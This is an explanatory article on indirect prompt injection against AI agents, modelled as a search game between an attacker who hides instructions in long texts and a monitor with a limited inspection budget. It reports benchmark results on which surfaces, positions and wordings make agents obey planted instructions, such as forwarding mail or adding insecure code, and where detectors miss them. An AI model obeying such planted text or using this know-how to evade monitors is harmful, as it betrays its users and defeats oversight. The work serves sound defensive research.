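# Search games for hidden instructions in long texts read by AI agents

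## What are hidden instructions, and why treat the search for them as a game?

A hidden instruction is text that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read, to make the agent act for the attacker. An agent here is a language model that can use tools to open web pages, read email and files, run code and send messages, and that chooses each step based on what it has read so far. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker leaves the text in a web page, an inbox or a code repository for an agent to open, instead of communicating with the agent directly.

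Many operators therefore run a monitor, a separate classifier or language model that inspects what the agent reads and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. Careful inspection takes time and money, and agents read a lot, so a monitor may not be able to examine all of it closely. The attacker has to choose where to put the instruction, and the monitor has to choose where to look. Mathematicians have studied problems like this since 1965, when Rufus Isaacs introduced search games, in which one player hides something and the other looks for it with limited means. The best choice for each player depends on what the other is likely to do.

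### How an agent comes to obey a stranger's text

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tests a working agent through real email, chat and web accounts, and formally describes what happens at each step. The agent's context is everything the model reads: the developers' rules, the user's request, the agent's own earlier messages and actions, and content from outside, such as search results, documents, emails and chat messages. Software joins these into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model reads the sequence and proposes either a reply or a tool call. If the tool call goes ahead, its result is added to the context and the process repeats.

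The rules and the request come from people with authority over the agent. Much of the rest is untrusted content, which is anything the agent reads that neither its user nor its operator wrote or vouches for. Once the software has joined everything together, though, an order from the user and a sentence in a stranger's email are both just text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to respect the labels, which helps, but this is learned behavior and the model can get it wrong. Agents also often have good reason to do what a document says. A user who asks an agent to install some software wants it to follow the steps in the README file. Zhao and colleagues found two recurring ways to mislead the agent. One was to mix a malicious step into an otherwise legitimate list of tasks. The other was to post a request in a group chat, where the agent trusted people whose identity nobody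 had verified.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions for an AI agent to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads this email along with the others and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

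A defence can check the text an agent reads or the actions it proposes. Anthropic runs probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and its coding agent, Claude Code, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar combination of a filter on incoming text and a gate that allows each proposed action, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. The search game is about checking incoming text, because where an instruction was hidden makes little difference to a check on the action itself.

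### The prompts in the preprints

The best-known case of hidden instructions came to light in July 2025, when Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) revealed that 17 research papers on the preprint server arXiv contained concealed messages asking AI tools for favourable reviews. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The messages were one to three sentences long, in white text or in type too small for a person to notice. A reviewer who pasted one of these papers into a chatbot would pass on the request without seeing it.

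Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, repeated the search and found 18 such papers. Most of the messages were just demands for praise or acceptance, but three papers contained a full outline of the review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention. One co-author, at the Korean university KAIST, told Nikkei Asia that the practice was inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn. Another, at Waseda University in Japan, defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin doesn't accept this explanation, and it seems hard to defend, because a trap would work just as well with a neutral instruction and these instructions consistently favoured the author.

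The effect of the messages is less clear. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own tests hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a critical review.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* describes one message at the end of an abstract and another in a results section, so a searcher can't rely on checking one place. Lin searched for phrases from known hidden messages. This works well when authors copy from one another, and the wording was often nearly identical, but it would miss messages that authors wrote themselves. Lin calls the count a lower bound for another reason: authors could add the text to the confidential submission and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

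### How exposed agents are now

The best models have become much harder to fool since then. The security firm Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. It selected the attacks from public competitions because they worked against many models. In September 2026 Anthropic published the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 tries. It was 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for the strongest model from any other company, Gemini 3.7 Flash. For most of the other models it was between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their injection probes, while the rival models may have had extra safeguards. Later that month Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, on every injection test in the document, its results were similar to or better than those of Opus 5, which had scored 4.8%.

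A fixed collection of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, Anthropic warns, because real attackers change their methods. The company therefore also reports a test in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. The attacker then had 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. It got through at least once in 31 of the 40, and in 18 with the probes switched on. Few real attackers have such advantages, since they don't know the details of the system they are attacking and every failed attempt risks giving them away. The 1.0% and the 31 out of 40 are results for the same model, and they differ largely because of how much the attacker could practise.

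People disagree about whether anyone can close that gap. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested with its safeguards in place. The article also noted that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

### Why a fixed inspection rule invites evasion

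Suppose a monitor reads only the first two pages of every document. This takes little compute and would catch a message at the end of an abstract, but it would miss every message in a results section. An attacker who learns the rule, or who tries a few placements and keeps the one that works, will start putting the instruction on page three. So even an excellent record on past attacks would be weak evidence that the monitor will catch the next one.

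Reading the last two pages instead leaves a different part of the text unread. An attacker can exploit any rule that always skips the same part, however sensible the reason for skipping it. Choosing at random which parts to read solves this problem, because no part is then always safe for the attacker.

The search becomes a game when careful inspection is too slow or too expensive to apply everywhere. For example, a quick scan might cover the whole text while a stronger model examines only a few passages closely. A monitor that can inspect everything carefully doesn't have to choose where to look.

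### The smallest case

Take a document in two equal halves, as an illustration. The monitor can inspect one half, and if the instruction is there the monitor always catches it. If the instruction is in the other half, the agent always follows it. The attacker's chance of success is then:

| | Monitor inspects first half | Monitor inspects second half |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker hides in first half | 0 | 1 |
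| Attacker hides in second half | 1 | 0 |

In this zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number in each cell gives the outcome for both. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player could always have done better by choosing differently.

So let them randomise. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Say the monitor inspects the first half with probability x and the attacker hides there with probability p. The attacker succeeds when the two choices differ, which happens with probability

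p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x.

If x = 1/2, this equals 1/2 whatever p is. The monitor can therefore hold the attacker to a 50% chance of success by tossing a fair coin to choose which half to inspect, even if the attacker knows it chooses this way. If p = 1/2, the result is also 1/2 whatever x is, so the attacker can secure 50% against any monitor. When both do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with that property is called an equilibrium, and the attacker's chance of success there, 50%, is the value of the game. If the monitor favors one half, the attacker can do better. For example, if the monitor inspects the first half 70% of the time, the attacker can hide the instruction in the second half and succeed 70% of the time.

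*Alignment Games* (2025) solves a version with costs c₁ and c₂, in which the amount at stake is c₁ + c₂ when the searcher and the hider pick different places and zero when they pick the same one. With two places, both players again choose each with probability 1/2, and the value of the game is (c₁ + c₂)/2. When both costs are 1, the game is equivalent to Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they don't.

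John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928 for every zero-sum game in which two players each have finitely many options. If both players may randomise, the highest average payoff that one can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can limit them. Without randomness, these two guarantees can be far apart. In the table above, even the best fixed choice by the monitor or the attacker is certain to lose against an opponent who knows it.

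The theorem lets whoever runs the monitor plan for an attacker who knows the inspection probabilities and responds perfectly. Against a capable opponent, this caution does not worsen the results. The attacker must not know the outcome of the random draw that decides what is inspected.

### Notation and assumptions

Real documents have more than two parts, monitors miss some hidden instructions, and agents ignore many of the instructions they read, so we need a few symbols to describe the full game.

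| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Segment | One of the n pieces into which the untrusted content is divided for inspection |
| v, the follow rate | The probability that the agent obeys an instruction in a given segment if the monitor does not catch it |
| d, the detection rate | The probability that the monitor catches an instruction in a segment it inspects |
| x, the inspection probability | The probability that the monitor inspects a given segment |
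| k, the attention budget | The number of segments the monitor can inspect |
| V, the value | The attacker's chance of success when both sides play the equilibrium |

Both v and d can differ from one segment to the next. An instruction in segment i escapes the monitor with probability 1 − dᵢxᵢ, so it succeeds with probability

vᵢ(1 − dᵢxᵢ).

The attacker looks for the segment where this is largest. The monitor sets the inspection probabilities, which sum to at most k, to make that maximum as small as possible.

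With two equal segments again, and assumed values of v = 0.2, d = 0.9 and k = 1, the monitor inspects each half with probability 0.5. The attacker's chance of success, V, is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.45), or 11%. It would be 20% with no monitor, and 2% if the monitor had enough budget to inspect both halves. An attacker who sent the document to a thousand agents with this protection could expect about 110 to obey.

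The basic model rests on four assumptions:

- **There is one instruction.** The attacker places it in a single segment and does not repeat it or split it up.
- **Both players know v and d for every segment.** Real attackers usually know less, which does the monitor no harm, because its guarantee holds against any placement. Errors in the monitor's own estimates are more serious, since the guarantee depends on them.
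- **Detection is independent.** The chance of catching an instruction in an inspected segment does not depend on which other segments the monitor inspects.
- **The loss equals the chance that the agent follows the instruction.** A flattering review and a stolen password count the same, and false alarms cost nothing.

A search found no published solution to this exact game. The nearest results are about hiding in general. *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (2026) lets the hider see part of the seeker's route and then move the treasure, while *Strategic hiding and exploration in networks* (2025) lets the hider choose the shape of a network as well as a place in it. Neither deals with text or with an agent that might ignore what it finds. The solution therefore has to combine general search-game theory with experiments published in 2025 and 2026 that measured how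 often agents follow hidden instructions and how often the instructions are detected.

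## Where do hidden instructions work, and where are they missed?

In the formula vᵢ(1 − dᵢxᵢ), the monitor chooses how to spread its inspections (xᵢ), but the follow rate vᵢ and the detection rate dᵢ have to come from experiments. If v and d were the same in every segment, the attacker would have no reason to prefer one segment and the monitor could spread its inspections evenly. Measurements from 2026 show that v differs greatly between kinds of source. Within a single text, the differences between front, middle and end are usually smaller, and studies disagree about them. Researchers know much less about how d varies.

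### Front, middle and end of a document

In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave language models four long-document tasks: reviewing a research paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change and summarising an email thread. They generated 100 documents for each task and used real ones, including rejected conference papers and emails from Enron. The texts ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. An attack succeeded if the model gave the paper at least 8 points out of 9, called the candidate qualified, approved the code, or put the attacker's link in the email summary.

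The researchers tested the instruction at the front, middle and end of each text. In a paper, these were the introduction, methodology and conclusion. In a résumé, they were the education section, the work experience and a footnote. In an email, they were the first sentence, the middle of an attachment and the last sentence, and in code, they were the first line, the middle and the last line. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They worded the instruction as if it came from someone in authority, which worked better than the other hand-written styles they tried.

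| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Résumé screening | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Email summary | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Code review | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Only the code review result clearly shows a weak position. With 100 documents per task, the 95% confidence interval around a rate can extend almost 10 percentage points either way, so the gap in the email results could be chance. The résumé results can't reveal a difference, because the attack succeeded every time wherever the instruction was. Some of the code review approvals would have happened anyway, since the model approved 13% of the changes when there was no hidden instruction.

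Newer models are still vulnerable to this kind of attack. Across the four tasks, the same style of instruction produced the attacker's preferred result 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, compared with 8% without it, and 98% of the time on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 10%. The position test, however, covered only the Llama model.

### The same text in a README and in a data file

A document reviewer reads one text, but an agent moves between files, web pages, messages and calendars. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the kind of source matters by placing identical text on 36 surfaces. The study used 30 long tasks in three areas: programming; office work across GitHub, Slack, Confluence and Jira; and general tool use such as banking and travel booking. It included 24 attacker goals, and scripts checked whether the agent had carried them out. The researchers counted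 only runs in which the agent had read the instruction, so a low success rate means that agents read it but did not complete the attacker's goal.

An agent running GPT-5.4 followed the instruction 2.6 times as often, on average, in a README or TODO file as in a code or data file. This is understandable. A README introduces a project and often tells the reader what to run, while a TODO file lists work that still needs doing. The average hides a lot of variation between goals, though, as these success rates in percent show:

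| What the instruction asked for | README | TODO | Code file | Data file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all the application's files | 86 | 61 | 19 | 30 |
| Add an insecure database query | 79 | 59 | 11 | 28 |
| Copy the system's account file | 17 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Write a discriminatory selection function | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 |

The remaining three goals, which included deleting a system file, succeeded at most 2% of the time on any surface. Most of the advantage of README and TODO files therefore comes from two requests that look like ordinary programming work. The request for a discriminatory function succeeded most often in code files. The agent may be more willing to follow a request found where a developer might have left it, although the experiment doesn't test this directly.

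The apparent source of a request also affects whether the agent follows it. GPT-5.4 copied the account file every time the request appeared in the user's message or a tool's description, but rarely when the same request came from a file.

The other two areas show similar differences. In general tool use, GPT-4o followed instructions in web pages and reviews 55% to 64% of the time, depending on the group of attacker goals, and instructions in emails 19% to 36% of the time. In office work, an instruction to spread a phishing message succeeded with GPT-5.4 in 23% of cases when placed in a GitHub comment, 17% in Slack, 9% in a Confluence page and 0% in a Jira ticket.

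Within each surface, Guo and colleagues also compared the start, the middle and the end:

| Area and model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office work, GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

Hidden instructions worked best at the end of the text in all three areas, but in coding the advantage was tiny. For GPT-5.4, moving an instruction from a code file to a README made far more difference than moving it within a file.

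### Different agents, different hiding places

The same text had very different effects on different agents. These are the overall success rates, again counting only instructions that the agent read:

| Model | Coding | Office work | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
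| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

The best hiding place also depends on the model. In tool use, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to instructions hidden in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to those in shared documents and calendar entries. A single ranking of hiding places may therefore not suit every agent that a monitor protects.

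GPT-5.6 gave the attacker the desired result 61% of the time in the document tasks, although it looks almost immune in this table. The two experiments used different requests and different wording. Guo and colleagues used one fixed template, mostly to request actions that could do obvious damage. The document tasks used claims of authority tailored to each situation, and the attacker often wanted only a favourable judgement. The tool-use tests also build on AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024, and developers may have trained newer models to resist attacks like those in it.

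Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *ToolHazard* how much wording alone can matter. They used language models to build 28 simulated systems, such as a hospital billing system and a railway booking service, and tested agents on 87 tasks of about 15 steps each. Across six ways of presenting the attacker's request, the success rate ranged from 1.2% to 59.1% against GPT-5 and from 3.5% to 63.2% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A measured v therefore applies to one combination of agent, surface, goal and wording. For planning, the monitor should use the highest rate a capable attacker could achieve in each place. Testing with a single fixed template is likely to underestimate that rate.

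Mou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded substantially more often when tools returned free-form text than when they returned JSON or YAML, two formats that label each piece of data. They suggest that the labels help the model separate data from instructions.

### An instruction has to reach the agent

These figures need one more adjustment for the game, because v also includes the chance that the agent reads the segment at all, which Guo and colleagues deliberately removed from their rates. This factor has a large effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its runs on coding tasks, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files.

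For example, if an agent obeys 90% of the instructions it reads in a README but opens the file only 5% of the time, an instruction hidden there succeeds in 4.5% of runs. If it obeys 60% of those it reads in a data file and opens that file 80% of the time, an instruction there succeeds in 48% of runs. The attacker would do better to use the data file, even though the agent trusts the README more.

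An assistant may also miss an instruction in the middle of a long upload. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied documents that trick chat assistants into storing false memories about the user. To make their tests realistic, they uploaded files to commercial assistants and asked how the contents appeared. Gemini said it receives a long document as two excerpts, one from the front and one from the back. If so, it would not see an instruction in the middle unless it fetched the rest of the file. Gemini described its input consistently across two sessions, but its description could still be wrong.

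If the description is accurate, v is close to zero in the middle because of the company's software, not because of how the model reads, and it could change suddenly if the company changed that software. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 stored false memories almost every time in a setup that copied ChatGPT's handling of documents and memories, and less often in setups that copied Claude's or Gemini's. So the follow rate depends partly on the software around the model, and an operator has to measure it on the system in use.

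### What happens as the text gets longer

The evidence suggests that surrounding a short instruction with a lot of harmless text does little to change its effect on undefended models. The added text has a larger effect on defences.

Liu and colleagues gave a model either the abstract of a paper, the abstract with two further sections, or the whole paper. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 92%, 93% and 98% of cases. Against MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in documents, it succeeded in 0%, 2% and 78%. With PromptLocate, which tries to find and remove the planted passage, the rates were 13%, 19% and 45%. MetaSecAlign 8B had allowed at most 1% of attacks to succeed on three older benchmarks with short texts. The larger 70B version may do better.

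The figures for the whole paper are oddly identical to the averages over all four tasks elsewhere in the study. For paper review alone, the study also gives 100% for MetaSecAlign and 56% for PromptLocate. If the averages ended up in the wrong table, the true increases were larger than those reported. There is an increase either way, but the experiment doesn't show whether the cause is the amount of extra text or the new position of the instruction within it.

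Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, made a similar comparison with question answering. They took 694 questions with short passages and used a language model to expand each passage with text on the same topic, to an average of 4,032 words. The attack success rates below, in percent, are averages over five styles of attack:

| Model and defence | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 87.2 | 87.4 |
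| Llama-3.1-70B, none | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, none | 76.5 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reminder to ignore instructions in the text | 43.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, warning about malicious content | 51.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, user's request repeated after the text | 29.4 | 25.5 |

Without a defence, the extra text raised or lowered the results by at most about 5 points. The reminder and the warning lost most or all of their benefit, which Phan and colleagues attribute to dilution. Repeating the user's request after the document worked about equally well at both lengths, probably because the repeated request stays close to where the model starts its answer, however long the document is.

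In the coding tests by Guo and colleagues, hidden instructions succeeded in 23.8% of tasks with one part, 12.2% of tasks with two or three parts, and 10.7% of tasks with four or five. The longer tasks gave the agent more work rather than more harmless text around the instruction, so this drop doesn't show that longer texts are safer. The researchers also compared files by length and found a weak tendency for longer ones to be safer, but with only 15 files, this could easily have been chance.

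A longer text does not reliably protect an undefended agent, and it can make a defence fail even if that defence passed its tests on short texts. The v in the game should therefore come from texts about as long as those the agent reads in practice.

### Do the position results agree?

Mou and colleagues also tested position in two ways. They varied when the agent came across the instruction during a task, and attacks worked better when this happened early. They also varied which field of a tool's response contained the instruction, and the last field worked best. These results are compatible because an agent can read an instruction near the start of a task and at the very end of a tool's response. The instruction is then fresh in its context when it chooses the next step, and the agent has many steps left to carry it out.

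The timing result conflicts with another experiment. Guo and colleagues took one office task with four surfaces and had GPT-5.4 read them in all 24 possible orders, over 1,440 runs. The attack succeeded in 6.8% of runs when the agent read the affected surface first, and in 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it read that surface second, third and fourth, with overlapping confidence intervals. This test isolates timing better, because every surface appeared equally often in each position. In the ToolHazard experiment, choosing an earlier point also meant choosing a different piece of data to carry the instruction, so the surface could explain part of the apparent timing effect. But 1,440 runs of a single task with such low success rates could miss a moderate effect.

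Within a text, the results range from no visible difference, in résumé screening, to a gap of 34 points between front and end in code review. There are several possible reasons:

- **The model.** The largest differences come from Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, both from 2024. GPT-5.4 showed a difference of about two points in coding and three in office work. But GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did different tasks, so the model may not be the cause.
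- **The task.** When an attack nearly always works, or nearly always fails, position has little room to matter.
- **The meaning of position.** Moving an instruction from a paper's introduction to its conclusion changes the text around it as well as its distance from the end. The last field of a tool's response is usually right next to the agent's next decision. The last line of a file might not be, if the agent opens several files at once.

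None of these experiments changes one factor while holding the others fixed. It is plausible that later text has more influence, since this pattern appears in several settings and would explain why repeating the user's request at the end works as a defence. The size of the effect in current models is uncertain, and relying on it in a monitor would be unwise.

In newer tests on code review, hidden instructions were almost as effective in the middle of the text as at the end, and far more effective there than at the front. With GPT-5.4, the middle was the least effective position only in coding, by 1.5 points. By contrast, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that language models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of a long input, and worst when it was in the middle. The two situations differ because a question specifies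 what the model should look for.

### What detectors miss

Liu and colleagues also ran nine detectors on their documents. A detector can achieve a perfect detection rate by flagging everything, so its miss rate means little without its false alarm rate. Two of the nine show the extremes. A detector based on the language model DistilBERT flagged every document, harmless or not, and one based on DeBERTa flagged none. Four others gave more informative results. Each cell gives the false alarm rate, followed by the miss rate:

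| Detector | Paper review | Résumé screening | Email summary | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.43 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.43 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.19 |
| PIShield | 0.00 / 0.34 | 0.00 / 0.45 | 0.00 / 0.85 | 0.00 / 0.13 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.04 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.42 | 0.01 / 0.98 | 0.00 / 0.37 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.75 / 0.00 | 0.41 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.05 |

The detection rate d is one minus the miss rate. For PIShield, which raised no false alarms in this test, d ranged from 0.15 for email to 0.87 for code. Prompt Guard 2 almost never missed an instruction but also flagged most of the harmless papers, emails and code changes, so few operators could act on every alarm. The same trade-off appeared on real documents, where cutting the text into smaller pieces reduced misses but increased false alarms.

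Detectors can do better in narrower settings. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they read documents. The classifiers reached an AUROC above 0.95 with as few as 125 training documents. This means they gave a randomly chosen poisoned document a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one more than 95% of the time. Every attack in the study was meant to plant a false memory, and this shared purpose may have made the poisoned documents easier to recognise. Even a detector with a high AUROC can produce many false alarms when attacks are rare.

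Some evidence suggests that detection gets worse as texts get longer. Phan and colleagues tested RAGDefender, a filter that compares passages with one another and removes suspicious ones. With Llama-3.1-70B, it reduced attack success on short texts from 70.5% to 52.3%. It did not help on long texts, where the rate was 81.0% with the filter and 75.5% without it. With Qwen3-30B, though, the results with the filter were about the same at both lengths. INDIRECT-PIA, a detector trained on labelled attacks, stopped nearly all attacks at both lengths. But against one style of attack, using it left the Llama model answering only 4% of the questions correctly on short texts and 20% on long ones.

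A monitor can't rely on the agent to report instructions that the monitor missed, because most failed instructions produce no warning. An operator who hears of few attempts may therefore still be facing many. Guo and colleagues found that when GPT-4o read an instruction and the attack failed, the model had ignored the instruction in 81.3% of cases and openly rejected it in only 0.7%. GPT-5.4 rejected 33.2% and ignored the rest. In the memory experiments, Pulipaka and colleagues examined cases where the model stored nothing after an attempt to change its conversational behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 41.9% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 3.3%.

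### Why both rates have to come from the same place

The document tasks make it possible to combine v and d, at least for whole documents. As an illustration, suppose PIShield inspects every document, and assume that its chance of catching an instruction doesn't depend on whether the model would have obeyed it. The attacker's chance of success is then the follow rate times the miss rate:

| Task | Follow rate | Miss rate | Success with the detector |
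|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Résumé screening | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Email summary | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Code review | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Email is the attacker's best choice of the four tasks, despite having the lowest follow rate, because the detector misses so many hidden instructions there. A defender who ranked the tasks by follow rate alone would therefore protect the wrong one. Measurements on real documents also favor email, with 0.67 for email and 0.18 for code.

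The same calculation isn't yet possible for positions within a text, because Liu and colleagues report detector errors by task rather than position, and Guo and colleagues measured positions but did not test detectors. A language-model monitor probably misses more instructions in long transcripts than in short ones, and most in the middle.

The missing detection rates could reverse the attacker's choice of position. In code review, agents followed hidden instructions 53% of the time at the front and 87% at the end. If a detector were equally good in both places, the end would be the better place to hide. But if, again as an illustration, it caught 30% of instructions at the front and 60% at the end, the attacker would succeed 37% of the time at the front and 35% at the end. The front would then be slightly better for the attacker, despite its lower follow rate.

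## If a monitor can read only part of the text, which parts should it read?

The monitor should inspect each segment just often enough that the attacker gains nothing by choosing it over the others. With two identical halves, that meant tossing a fair coin to decide which half to read. Real segments differ in how often the agent obeys an instruction there and how often inspection catches one, so their inspection probabilities must also differ, and can be found with a few lines of algebra.

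### Finding the inspection probabilities

An instruction in segment i succeeds with probability vᵢ(1 − dᵢxᵢ), and the monitor can inspect k of the n segments. Suppose the monitor wants to hold the attacker's chance of success to some ceiling V, wherever the instruction is. If the follow rate in a segment is already at or below V, the monitor can leave that segment alone. In every other segment it has to inspect often enough that

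vᵢ(1 − dᵢxᵢ) = V.

Dividing by vᵢ and rearranging gives

xᵢ = (1 − V/vᵢ)/dᵢ.

A smaller x would let the attacker exceed the ceiling by hiding there, while a larger x would use up inspections that the monitor needs elsewhere.

A lower ceiling takes more inspections, because x rises in every inspected segment as V falls. The monitor can therefore keep lowering V until its budget runs out, which happens when the inspection probabilities add up to k. Writing Σ for a sum over the inspected segments,

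Σ 1/dᵢ − V Σ 1/(vᵢdᵢ) = k,

and so

V = (Σ 1/dᵢ − k) / Σ 1/(vᵢdᵢ).

The sums include only segments with a follow rate above V, so they depend on the value we want to find. We can find V by sorting the segments from highest to lowest follow rate and calculating V for the top segment alone, then for the top two, the top three, and so on. The largest result is the correct one, because adding a segment to the sums always moves V towards that segment's follow rate. If that rate is above the current V, the ceiling was too low to hold for that segment and has to rise, and if it is below, the segment didn't need inspecting.

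Let pᵢ be the probability that the attacker hides the instruction in segment i. Inspecting that segment lowers the attacker's overall chance of success by pᵢvᵢdᵢ. The attacker makes this reduction equal across the segments the monitor inspects, so that the monitor gains nothing by concentrating on one of them. This means pᵢ is proportional to 1/(vᵢdᵢ) in those segments and zero in the others. The attacker then succeeds with probability at least V, however the monitor uses its k inspections. Since the monitor can also keep that probability from exceeding V, this pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

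*Two hide-search games with rapid strategies for multiple parallel searches* (Creasey, 2022) solves this game, though its purpose was to let video game characters choose their next position unpredictably within a few milliseconds. In Creasey's game, the hider earns a reward that depends on the place it chooses, and incurs a penalty if a searcher has chosen the same place. Setting the reward to vᵢ and the penalty to vᵢdᵢ turns this into the monitor's problem. The slowest step in the solution is sorting the places, so a monitor could recalculate its plan for every document with very little computation.

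### A code change in three segments

Suppose a monitor can inspect only one of three equal segments of a code change, and catches 80% of the instructions in whichever segment it inspects. This example uses the follow rates that Liu and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B in code review, which were 0.53 at the front, 0.85 in the middle and 0.87 at the end.

For the end segment alone, the formula gives V = 0.17. For the middle and the end together it gives 0.516, and for all three it gives 0.522. The largest is 0.522, so the monitor inspects all three segments at least occasionally:

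| Segment | Follow rate | Monitor inspects | Attacker hides there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.53 | 2% | 45% |
| Middle | 0.85 | 48% | 28% |
| End | 0.87 | 50% | 27% |

The attacker succeeds 52% of the time. If the monitor instead gives each segment an equal chance of inspection, the attacker hides the instruction at the end and succeeds 64% of the time. The best fixed rule is to inspect the end every time, but then the attacker hides the instruction in the middle and succeeds 85% of the time. The monitor does the same amount of work in all three cases.

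Most of the improvement comes from choosing what to read at random, which lowers the attacker's success rate from 85% to 64%. Choosing the right probabilities lowers it by another 12 points, to 52%. Inspecting the front segment contributes little to this. If the monitor ignored that segment and divided its inspections almost evenly between the other two, the attacker would hide the instructions there and succeed 53% of the time.

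### Why the attacker often hides in the weakest place

The attacker chooses the front 45% of the time, although the agent is least likely to obey an instruction there. The monitor almost never looks at the front, which makes up for the agent's lower obedience. Against this monitor, an instruction has a 52% chance of success in any of the three segments, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one.

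The 45% figure comes from the attacker's need to leave the monitor with no best place to look. An instruction at the front would fail nearly half the time even if the monitor missed it, so catching one there is worth less than catching one at the end. If the attacker used all three places equally, the monitor would ignore the front and concentrate on the end. The attacker therefore has to hide instructions at the front more often to make it equally worth inspecting.

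Creasey gives a simple example of the same effect. Alice and Bob each pick a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers differ, Bob pays Alice her number in dollars, and if they match, Alice pays Bob 10 dollars. Neither should ever pick a number below 5. Among the rest, Alice should pick 5 most often, about 19% of the time, and 10 least often, about 14%. Bob should guess 10 about 28% of the time and 5 only about 4%. High numbers pay Alice more, so Bob guesses them more often, which makes the lower numbers in this range a reasonable choice for Alice.

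This makes a monitor's own records misleading. In the code example, 45% of the hidden instructions are at the front, but the monitor inspects the front so rarely that only 3% of the instructions it catches are there. An operator who looked at the catches would conclude that attackers avoid the front, and might inspect it even less. An operator who knew where all the instructions were might instead move most of the inspections to the front. Either change would make the monitor do worse against an attacker who noticed it.

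The 45% is also sensitive to small changes in the follow rate. If the rate at the front were 0.51 instead of 0.53, the attacker would never hide instructions there. The monitor's strategy changes much more gradually, with the front's share of inspections falling from 2% to zero. The game is therefore more useful for deciding where to inspect than for predicting where attackers will hide instructions.

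### When the monitor sees less well in the middle

Suppose, again as an illustration, that the monitor catches only 50% of the instructions it inspects in the middle, still catches 80% at the front and the end, and everything else stays the same. V rises to 0.59, which is above the follow rate at the front, so the attacker doesn't hide instructions there and the monitor doesn't inspect it. The monitor inspects the middle 60% of the time and the end 40%. The attacker hides instructions in the middle 62% of the time and at the end 38%.

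The monitor spends more of its budget on the middle after it becomes worse at detecting instructions there. To lower the attacker's success rate in the middle from 85% to 59%, it has to catch about 30% of the instructions hidden there. This requires inspecting the middle 38% of the time if the detection rate is 0.8, and 60% of the time if it is 0.5. If the monitor moved its inspections to the end, where they work better, the attacker would hide instructions in the middle.

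This makes sense only if the attacker responds to the monitor. If attackers always hid instructions in the same proportions across segments, the monitor should read the segments where an inspection prevents the most successful attacks, and poor detection in a segment would be a reason to read it less often.

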